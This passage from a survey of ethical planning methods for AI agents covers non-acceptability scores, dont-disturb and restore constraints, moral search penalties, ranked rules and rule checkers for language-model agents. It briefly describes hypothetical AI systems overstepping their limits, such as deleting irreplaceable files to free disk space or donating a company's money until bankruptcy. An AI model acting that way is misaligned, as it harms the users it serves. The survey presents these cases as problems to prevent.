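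Kolker and colleagues allow for such values with *utility classes*. Any gain in a higher class outweighs every gain in a lower one, so no number of apples can equal a holiday. They acknowledge that this goes wrong when a tiny chance of the holiday requires giving up an apple every day for life.

### A separate measure of worth for each theory

In 2025, Kolker and colleagues extended the procedure from single actions to policies. They started from a *Markov decision process*, a standard model that lists states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Such a model normally gives each transition a single number as its reward. They replaced this reward with several *moral considerations*, each with its own kind of value, way of combining values with probabilities, and order of preference.

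For utilitarianism, the values are numbers, and the program takes their probability-weighted average. For an absolute ban on stealing, the only values are "law broken" and "law not broken", and a policy breaks the law if it has any chance of leading to a theft.

The modeller also ranks the theories, with ties allowed. If a higher-ranked theory favours one policy over another, a lower-ranked theory can't supply an attack in the other direction. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the sum, across all the theories, of the probability that it ends in an outcome open to attack. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest total.

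### The lost insulin

Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his next delivery is two hours away. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Each death has a value of −10.

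Hal survives two hours of waiting with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so waiting has an expected utility of −8.4. Stealing immediately has an expected utility of 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. Waiting an hour and then stealing has an expected utility of −8. The planner discards this last option because it is worse than stealing immediately by the utilitarian measure and no better under the ban.

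Utilitarianism favours stealing and the ban favours waiting, and whichever theory ranks higher decides the matter. If they rank equally, the planner compares the possible attacks:

| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Utilitarian attack | Attack based on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | no | no |
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | yes | no |
| Wait | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | yes | no |
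| Steal | both live | 0.60 | no | yes |
| Steal | only Hal dies | 0.15 | no | yes |
| Steal | only Carla dies | 0.15 | no | yes |
| Steal | both die | 0.10 | no | yes |

Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and stealing has 1.0, so Hal waits and probably dies. (Read literally, the published formula counts every attacking argument separately, which would give stealing a score of 3. The paper's worked example counts each outcome once per theory, as here.)

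Stealing is certain to break the ban, so it scores at least 1. Waiting scores at most 1 as long as utilitarianism is the only theory it violates. Stealing can therefore at best tie with waiting, even if it is certain to save a thousand people who would otherwise die.

### The algorithm and its tests

The planner first searches a graph of state-time pairs, starting from the initial state with rough estimates of how good each node is under each consideration. It repeatedly updates these estimates from the nodes that follow and explores only actions that still look promising. It discards an option if another is at least as good under every consideration and better under at least one. After this search, it lists the possible histories of each remaining policy, constructs the arguments and picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

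Kolker and colleagues tested it on a longer version of Hal's problem, with twenty steps of ten minutes each. Hal has a 60% chance of dying at each step without insulin. On the way to Carla's house, he has a 20% chance of being arrested and forced to wait. He then has to search for the insulin, and he can leave money for it. Once he has taken it, Carla has a 10% chance of dying at each step. They also split the utilitarian theory in two, with one part for each person's life.

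| Theories | Policy chosen | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lives, equal rank | steal | 0.109 | 44.5 |
| Carla's life ranked first | wait | 0 | 44.7 |
| Hal's life ranked first | steal | 0 | 44.0 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, equal rank | steal | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing without compensation | steal, leave the larger sum | 0.147 | 57.7 |

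Kolker and colleagues suggest that the score of 0.109 comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. That seems wrong, because no other policy gives Hal a better chance, so those outcomes have a defence. The number fits the risk to Carla. Hal gets as far as stealing with probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128, and Carla then has an 85% chance of dying over the remaining eighteen steps, which gives 0.109. The ban adds the 0.128 chance of a theft, for a total of 0.237. The larger sum covers Carla's costs 70% of the time, so the ban on uncompensated theft adds only 0.3 × 0.128, giving 0.147. (The published table ranks Carla's life below Hal's in that last run, but the score is the one that equal ranks would produce.)

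This calculation also explains why Hal now tries to steal under an equally ranked ban, although he waited in the two-hour version. The ban counts against the policy only in histories that contain a theft. The attempt scores well partly because Hal usually dies or gets arrested before he can steal.

The model can also include ordinary goals and costs. Kolker and colleagues give the example of a system that invests a company's money and, if guided only by ethics, would donate to charity until the company went bankrupt. They prevent this with a budget. In Hal's case, each step without insulin costs 1 and the budget is 18.5, so the planner excludes waiting for all twenty steps. The chosen policy involves stealing, yet it has a non-acceptability of 0 even with the ban in force, because every policy within the budget breaks the ban. The choice of budget can therefore make a theft look fully acceptable.

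The test problem had only 286 state-time pairs, and the planner explored 243 of them in the runs shown above. Each running time is an average of five runs on a laptop. The tests compared different sets of theories and ranks on the same planner, so they don't measure its performance against other planners. A policy can have exponentially many histories, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

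### Ranking theories or weighing them

Kolker and colleagues leave choosing and ranking the moral theories to the people who must approve a system before its release, such as its owners, regulators or those it affects. These people may disagree, as Hal and Carla presumably would about how to rank each other's lives, and the model includes no procedure for deciding whose ranking applies.

Strict ranking also leads to extreme results when outcomes are uncertain. If Carla's life ranks first, any risk to her rules out the theft, even if the theft would almost certainly save Hal. Ranking Hal's life first would instead justify any risk to Carla for the slightest improvement in his chances. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories giving some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical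 when it is uncertain whether those reasons apply.

The main alternative is to give each theory a *credence*, a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how confident someone is in it or how many people support it. The program multiplies each theory's score for an action by that theory's credence and adds up the results. A large benefit under one theory can then outweigh a small objection under another. But this requires scores that are comparable across theories. A theory with few supporters can dominate the decision if it assigns enormous negative values to what it forbids. Ranking avoids this problem because it never compares scores across theories.

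Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should also depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin in a hospital under blockade. The robot predicts that the blockade will last, in which case saving the insulin would save more lives, but a more thorough analysis would have shown that the blockade would probably end soon. Szabo and Modgil would therefore give utilitarianism less weight when the robot assesses saving the insulin, but not when it assesses saving the patient.

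If moral theories are weighted differently for different actions, an action can lose even though every theory prefers it. This has been proved for a broad class of methods. Suppose utilitarianism scores action $a$ at 10 and action $b$ at 9, and deontology scores them at 2 and 1. If the credences in utilitarianism and deontology are 0.1 and 0.9 for $a$, but 0.5 each for $b$, then $a$ gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and $b$ gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so $b$ wins.

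Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a fault. It looks more like a reason to handle the robot's problem differently. The robot is unsure about a fact, whether the blockade will end, but lowering the weight of utilitarianism treats this as doubt about morality. A utilitarian calculation can already include the probability that the blockade ends.

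### Is a bad outcome too easy to excuse?

Retrospection might seem to favour options whose worst outcome is easy to excuse. Suppose a rescue robot can either save ten people for certain or take a 51% chance of saving twenty and otherwise save nobody. The gamble saves 10.2 people on average, so under utilitarianism it has a non-acceptability of 0 and the safe option has 1. If the gamble fails, ten people die whom the safe option would have saved, and the justification for gambling is that it saves slightly more people on average.

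The best reply to the charge of making excuses is that the agent can't make up a justification afterwards. The justification has to rest on the probabilities available beforehand, and it fails if any alternative had a better expectation. Hansson also tells the agent to look for the probable outcomes that are hardest to defend, which makes inconvenient ones harder to ignore. This answers the charge, but people who dislike the gamble will still object, for the same reasons they reject maximising expected utility.

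A more serious problem is that non-acceptability measures how likely an indefensible outcome is, but not how bad it is. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of killing a thousand people, and another kills nobody but has a 2% chance of involving a trivial lie. If utilitarianism and a ban on lying have equal rank, the first policy scores 0.01 and the second 0.02, so the planner chooses the first, which kills ten people on average. Ranking utilitarianism first would correct this, but then the smallest gain in expected utility would justify any lie.

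### Comparing outcomes without tracing causes

This method compares outcomes and arguments without determining which action caused which harm. Hal's death while waiting and Carla's death after the theft each count as −10, whereas a no-harm test would count only the death that followed from an action. The 2023 version includes a do-no-harm theory whose criterion is whether an outcome "caused harm", but the program only checks for facts the modeller has listed as forbidden.

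The method therefore has trouble with Shooting Match, in which Adam shoots Victor just before Barney would have. If Barney is certain to shoot, Victor dies whatever Adam does, so a theory that counts only deaths provides no attack on Adam's choice, and his non-acceptability is 0. If there is a 0.1% chance that Barney will not shoot, Victor might survive if Adam does not shoot, and Adam's non-acceptability rises to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness, which depends on how much Adam raised the chance of death, would rise from 0 to only 0.001.

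## Building planners that produce permissible plans

Testing finished plans can rule out a harmful plan, but it doesn't help find a better one. A planner can also apply moral limits while it chooses actions. Weld and Etzioni (1994) adapted an existing planning method to do this in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*. They worried, for example, that a program asked to bring disk use below 90% might do so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

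### Leaving things alone and putting them back

Weld and Etzioni let the user state two kinds of constraint. A *dont-disturb* constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false, even to carry out the user's orders. For example, the agent refuses to free disk space if it can do so only by destroying valuable files. A *restore* constraint names a condition that the agent may make false temporarily but should make true again by the end, unless that would prevent it from carrying out the user's orders. The agent will therefore leave a file uncompressed if an order can't be carried out otherwise.

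The boiler robot shows why both are useful. Under "don't disturb the heating", the robot could never switch the boiler off to repair it. Under "restore the heating", it can switch the boiler off as long as it plans to switch it on again.

Let $W_0$ be the initial state and $W_j$ the state after the $j$-th action. A plan of $n$ actions satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if

$$W_0 \models C \ \Rightarrow\ W_j \models C \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

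For restore($C$), only the final state $W_n$ counts, and the constraint lapses if the goal itself requires $C$ to be false.

The planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. Suppose the constraint is that every file must be either on the disk or on a backup tape, and the planner considers deleting *paper.tex*. It works out that the deletion breaks the constraint if the file is not on tape. It then has four possible responses:

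- It can *disavow* the problem if the effect already held at the start. That fails here, because the file exists.
- It can *confront* the problem if the harmful effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. Deleting a file has no such condition.
- It can *evade* the problem by making the rest of the constraint true, here by copying the file to tape first.
- Otherwise, it must *refuse* the action and look for another way to free the space.

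Each check takes time proportional to the length of the action's effects times the length of the constraint, so it takes far less computation than the no-harm test of Lindner and colleagues. But it relies on the strong assumptions that the agent is the only source of change and that the modeller has listed everything each action changes. In the encoding of the switch story used earlier, pulling only moves a lever, so pulling would pass this check.

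The constraint applies only to conditions that hold at the start. If a user wants her files kept private and one of them is already public, the agent must not expose any others, but it need not make that one private. Weld and Etzioni chose this rule so that constraints could never contradict each other. Suppose one constraint protects a file's being readable and another protects its being unreadable. If they required the file to be in both states, they would be inconsistent, and no program can detect every such inconsistency. Because they only forbid changes, they require the agent to leave the setting alone, and an agent that does nothing obeys any set of them.

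The same rule does not protect anything created during the plan. If the agent saves a user's only draft as a new file and later deletes that file to free space, it breaks no constraint, because the file was not on disk or tape at the start.

To satisfy restore constraints, the planner first finds a plan for the goal. It then adds a clean-up goal for each thing the plan has disturbed, and abandons any clean-up goal it cannot achieve. This can leave damage that a different plan would have avoided. For example, a robot that can fetch a ladder along a path or through a flower bed may choose the flower bed in the first phase, and then be unable to restore the flowers in the second. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they examined, and suggest that it is rare where most actions are reversible, as in software and kitchens.

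### A moral penalty in the search

Benninger tried to build the no-harm test into A\*, a standard search method. A\* develops many partial plans at once and always extends the one with the lowest value of $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$, where $g$ is the cost so far and $h$ is an estimate of the remaining cost. Benninger adds a third term:

$$f(n) = g(n) + w \cdot g_{\text{moral}}(n) + h(n)$$

To find $g_{\text{moral}}$, the program runs every shortened version of the partial plan, counts how many of the present harmful facts each version would have avoided, and uses the highest count. If every action costs 1 and the weight $w$ is 10, a partial plan with one avoidable harm ranks behind harmless ones that are up to ten steps longer.

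The planner can't discard a partial plan that contains avoidable harm, because a later action may undo the harm. In the injure-and-heal example, the plan has an avoidable injury after its first action and passes the test after its second. The penalty therefore only postpones such plans. It can postpone the shortest permissible plan for so long that the planner returns a longer one.

A plan of 22 actions has about 4.2 million shortened versions, and computing the penalty after each action as the plan is built takes about 8.4 million simulated runs. One version of the program stores the state each shortened plan has reached, so it only has to simulate one more step for each. The number of stored states still doubles with every added action.

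Benninger tested the planner on a variant of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. The player can kill a cat by walking onto its square or pushing a crate onto it, and a train crashes if a crate is on the track when it passes. Ordinary A\* caused a crash in the first of four problems and killed the cat in the other three. The table gives the number of steps in each plan, and the search times in seconds when the planner had no useful estimate of the remaining distance.

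| Problem | Steps, ordinary plan | Steps, permissible plan | Full penalty | Penalty that stops at the first avoidable harm | Penalty for every harmful fact, avoidable or not | No penalty, test finished plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | over 3,600 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 744 | 851 |

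The accurate penalty failed. The planner did much better with a crude penalty, or with no penalty and a test at the end. Testing at the end is fast because the program first compares each finished plan with doing nothing. An agent that does nothing never kills the cat, so this one comparison is enough to reject most bad plans. In problem 4, the program tested 4,674 finished plans this way.

The only difference between problems 3 and 4 is that problem 4 includes an unpreventable train crash at the first step, which made the search almost 4,000 times slower. The accepted plan in problem 3 ends without harm, but every plan in problem 4 ends with the crash, so the program has to try all 4.2 million shortened versions of the accepted plan. The crude penalty cut the number of partial plans the planner extended from 26,330 to 9,553, but most of the time went on checking the shortened versions. Deleting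 unavoidable harms from the problem description would help, but deciding which harms are unavoidable can be harder than the no-harm test.

A standard estimate of the remaining distance did not help much either. It does not account for harm, so it kept guiding the planner towards shorter routes that went over the cat.

The benchmark also has a flaw that can affect the verdicts. Its actions include positions, as in "move right from square 1 to square 2". If the program leaves out the first of two moves, the player is on the wrong square for the second, so the program skips that as well. It can then overlook a shortened plan that would have prevented a crash, and permit a plan it should reject. Describing the action as "move right" fixes this, but in a small example it raised the time to translate the problem from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds, so Benninger ran the benchmark with the flawed description.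 What counts as leaving out an action evidently depends on how the modeller divides the agent's abilities into actions.

Benninger suggests forbidding all temporary avoidable harm so that the planner could permanently discard harmful partial plans. That would be close to using only dont-disturb constraints, and the boiler would again stay broken.

### Choosing the least bad plan

Sometimes every available plan breaks some rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues deal with this by ranking the rules in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). Their earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes the method for an uncrewed aircraft. In normal flight, the aircraft uses plans that its designers have already checked against the rules of the air. If no such plan applies, or one has failed, it requests emergency plans from a separate planner, each labelled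 with the rules it would break.

The aircraft compares two plans at the highest rank where they break different numbers of rules, and prefers the one that breaks fewer. In one scenario it is low on fuel and has three places to land:

| Landing site | Rules it would break, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | don't damage critical infrastructure (4), don't hit objects on the ground (3), don't fly below 500 feet (2), don't damage the aircraft (1) |
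| Field with people in it | don't hit people (5), don't fly below 500 feet (2) |
| Empty public road | don't damage critical infrastructure (4), don't fly below 500 feet (2) |

The aircraft lands on the road, which breaks two rules. Landing in the field with people would also break only two, but one of them has rank 5. Landing in the field with power lines would break as many rank-4 rules as landing on the road, but more rank-3 rules. If the road were closed, the aircraft would choose the field with power lines over the field with people, even though this breaks four rules instead of two, because no number of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a higher-ranked one.

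The method records only whether a plan breaks a rule. A plan that endangers one person therefore counts the same as one that endangers fifty, and the size of the risk makes no difference once the planner has labelled it a violation. Huemer describes the same problem with strict ranking in moral theories generally.

Because the rule is so simple, one can prove that the agent follows it by *model checking*, which explores every possible run of a model of the system. In a scenario where another aircraft is on a collision course, Dennis and colleagues let each emergency plan either succeed or fail. They proved that whenever the agent broke a rule, every plan it had not yet tried broke a rule at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) lists other ways to vary the model, such as changing which landing sites are available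 or trying every combination of violated rules.

The guarantee, in the 2016 paper's words, is that the agent chooses the best plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof still holds if the planner wrongly labels the field with people as empty and therefore lands the aircraft on them.

Nor does such a proof establish that the moral values are right. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that having the people concerned approve the values in advance is not enough either. They built a smart home that reasons by double effect, and gave "the lights are on" a value of −1 because lighting uses electricity. In a fire after dark, people can leave only if they can see. Having the lights on is then a means to their safety, and double effect forbids using anything bad as a means, so the house does not evacuate. Someone could easily have approved each value without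 foreseeing this. (In the simplified model they print, the evacuation also fails two other conditions. The lights being on is listed as intended although it has a negative value, and no intended consequence has a positive one.)

Dennis and Fisher are inclined to record the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to anything. That seems right for the lights, but the same change permits pushing the big man off the footbridge once the modeller records his death separately from his position on the track.

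### Ranking values that extend over time

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) also ranks values, but states them in the temporal logic that Parker and colleagues use for outcomes. A value can therefore apply to the whole course of a plan. For example, "$G$ not dangerous" means that the robot never does anything dangerous. The method compares two plans at the highest rank where they satisfy different values. One plan is better if, at that rank, it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. If each satisfies a value that the other doesn't, neither is better. A second version of the rule avoids most of these stalemates by counting the values each plan satisfies.

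The agent's goal goes into the same list, and Grandi and colleagues call the goal's rank the agent's *degree of morality*. The lower the goal ranks, the more moral the agent is. Their example is a hospital robot that is delivering blood and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near an operating theatre. The robot's values rank never being dangerous above never annoying anyone. Its goal is to arrive, preferably without delay.

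| Situation | Order of priority | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery, far from the theatre | safety, politeness, goal | asks |
| Urgent delivery, far from the theatre | safety, goal, politeness | sounds the horn |
| Urgent delivery, near the theatre | safety, goal, politeness | asks |

In the second row, the goal overrides politeness. In the third, sounding the horn would violate safety, which overrides the goal. If the goal ranked first, the robot would sound its horn outside the theatre during an operation, so Grandi and colleagues advise designers to rule out that ranking.

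It is odd, though, that the robot becomes less moral when a surgeon urgently needs blood, because the urgency is itself a moral reason. A modeller could express it better by adding "the patient gets blood in time" to the values, above politeness. The robot would then do the same things without anyone having to lower its level of morality.

A program can compare two given plans in polynomial time. Deciding whether any better plan exists within a given length is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself.

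### From principles to costs

Most planning programs read problems written in PDDL, a standard planning language with no dedicated syntax for moral rules. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny 2021) proposes "ethical rules" that express preferences among ethically charged features of plans, and translates them into *soft goals*, which make a plan better if met but are not required. Jedwabny's 2022 thesis introduces PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for writing such rules. A program can translate the rules into ordinary PDDL by giving some actions higher costs, so any planner that minimises cost can take them into account.

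Unlike ranks, costs add up. If a lie costs 10 and an injury costs 50, the planner will injure someone to avoid telling six lies. To reproduce a strict ranking, the cost of an injury has to exceed the total cost of all the lies a plan could contain.

Writing the rules for each new situation takes a lot of work, so *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) gives part of it to a language model. The user supplies the planning problem in PDDL, any assumptions about the situation, and some broad principles such as beneficence or privacy. The model proposes rules for this problem, with a justification for each. For example, beneficence might justify an unauthorised short cut when a passenger urgently needs a doctor, but not on a leisure trip. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. The language model then writes the rules in PDDL-Ethical, the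 user reviews the code, and a classical planner, Fast Downward, finds a plan. The system shows this plan next to the one the same planner finds without the rules.

In an earlier evaluation of the method, the generated rules had a similarity score of 0.82, and the model succeeded in generating code 82.2% of the time. The score comes from Sentence-BERT, a program that converts sentences into lists of numbers to compare their meanings. Two rules with nearly the same words can score as similar even if one permits what the other forbids, so a high score does not make a rule morally sound. The success rate does not measure how often the successful code produced an acceptable plan. Neither figure measures how well people catch the model's mistakes, although the design relies on them to do so. Zhong and colleagues assume that users can read PDDL, but they concede that experts in fields such as elderly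 care are unlikely to be able to.

They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight model from early 2025, so a current model might well do better. Still, language models are known to have difficulty planning under added conditions. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard puzzles, for example that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. This roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models, both when they wrote the plan themselves and when they translated the problem into a formal language for a solver. The constraints had no moral content, but a moral rule is given to the model in the same form.

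### Explaining why another plan would be better

The 2020 system by Krarup and colleagues, the one with the care robot that can lie or beg, describes in words how two plans differ morally, so the user doesn't have to work this out by comparing them side by side. To build the alternative plan, the program adds the user's suggestion to the planning problem as a constraint and reruns the original planner. It checks that the new plan would also work in the original problem, and judges both plans by the principle the user has chosen. The user can then suggest a further change to the new plan.

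Because this is a wrapper around an existing planner, users can keep a planner and a model of the world that they already trust. But the planner returns only one plan for each suggestion. If that plan is impermissible, another plan with the same change might be permissible, so a user may be wrong to conclude that the suggestion was bad.

Explaining a choice between two plans is simpler when values are ranked, because the highest rank at which the plans differ is the reason for preferring one of them. For plans judged by their consequences, *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, by Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, uses answer set programming so that existing explanation techniques for that method can be applied. Sarmiento and colleagues' causal program also uses answer set programming.

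### Checking the actions of language-model agents

A language model that plans directly has no list of costs or constraints for a designer to edit. One option is to check its proposed actions before it acts, as the logic-based checker did with the bleach and ammonia. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes such a check, which ranks rules instead of rejecting every violation. An agent or planner proposes several actions, and a short C program compares them, starting with the most important rule. Protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40.

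If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth breaks a rule with priority 100 and lying breaks one with priority 50, so the program ranks lying above telling the truth without needing a special exception for attackers. It still records the lie as a violation, so a reviewer can see which rule the lie broke. If two actions break the same number of rules at each priority level, the program reports that it can't decide, and a person can step in or add a rule.

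As in the aircraft example, the program counts the rules an action breaks but doesn't measure how badly it breaks them. If the modeller classifies both options in the switch story as endangering life, the program rates one death and five deaths as equally bad.

Drechsler and Plump also allow "hard" rules, which take precedence over all the others. In their example, non-discrimination is a hard rule but protection of life is not, so the program rejects a discriminatory action that would save someone a minor inconvenience. But it would also reject a discriminatory action that was the only way to avoid endangering a life. The designer could give the two rules equal priority by making protection of life hard as well, but would then have to decide whether any risk to life, however small, violates it.

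They also want to use the results in training, for example by turning the program's verdicts into examples of better and worse behaviour. So far they have produced only worked examples and have run no tests on language-model agents. CAPSafe, the household benchmark described earlier, measured whether language models' plans were safe but does not provide a way to repair them.

Any such check also needs someone or something to decide which rules an action breaks. The C program receives "this is a deliberate lie" or "this endangers human life" as a yes or no. A map may be enough to provide that answer for a robot near an operating theatre. For an assistant that writes to people, someone or something must judge whether a message gives honest advice or applies misleading emotional pressure, and Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that their program can't tell. If another language model makes that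 judgment, the ranking will be exact, but the verdict will be only as reliable as that model.
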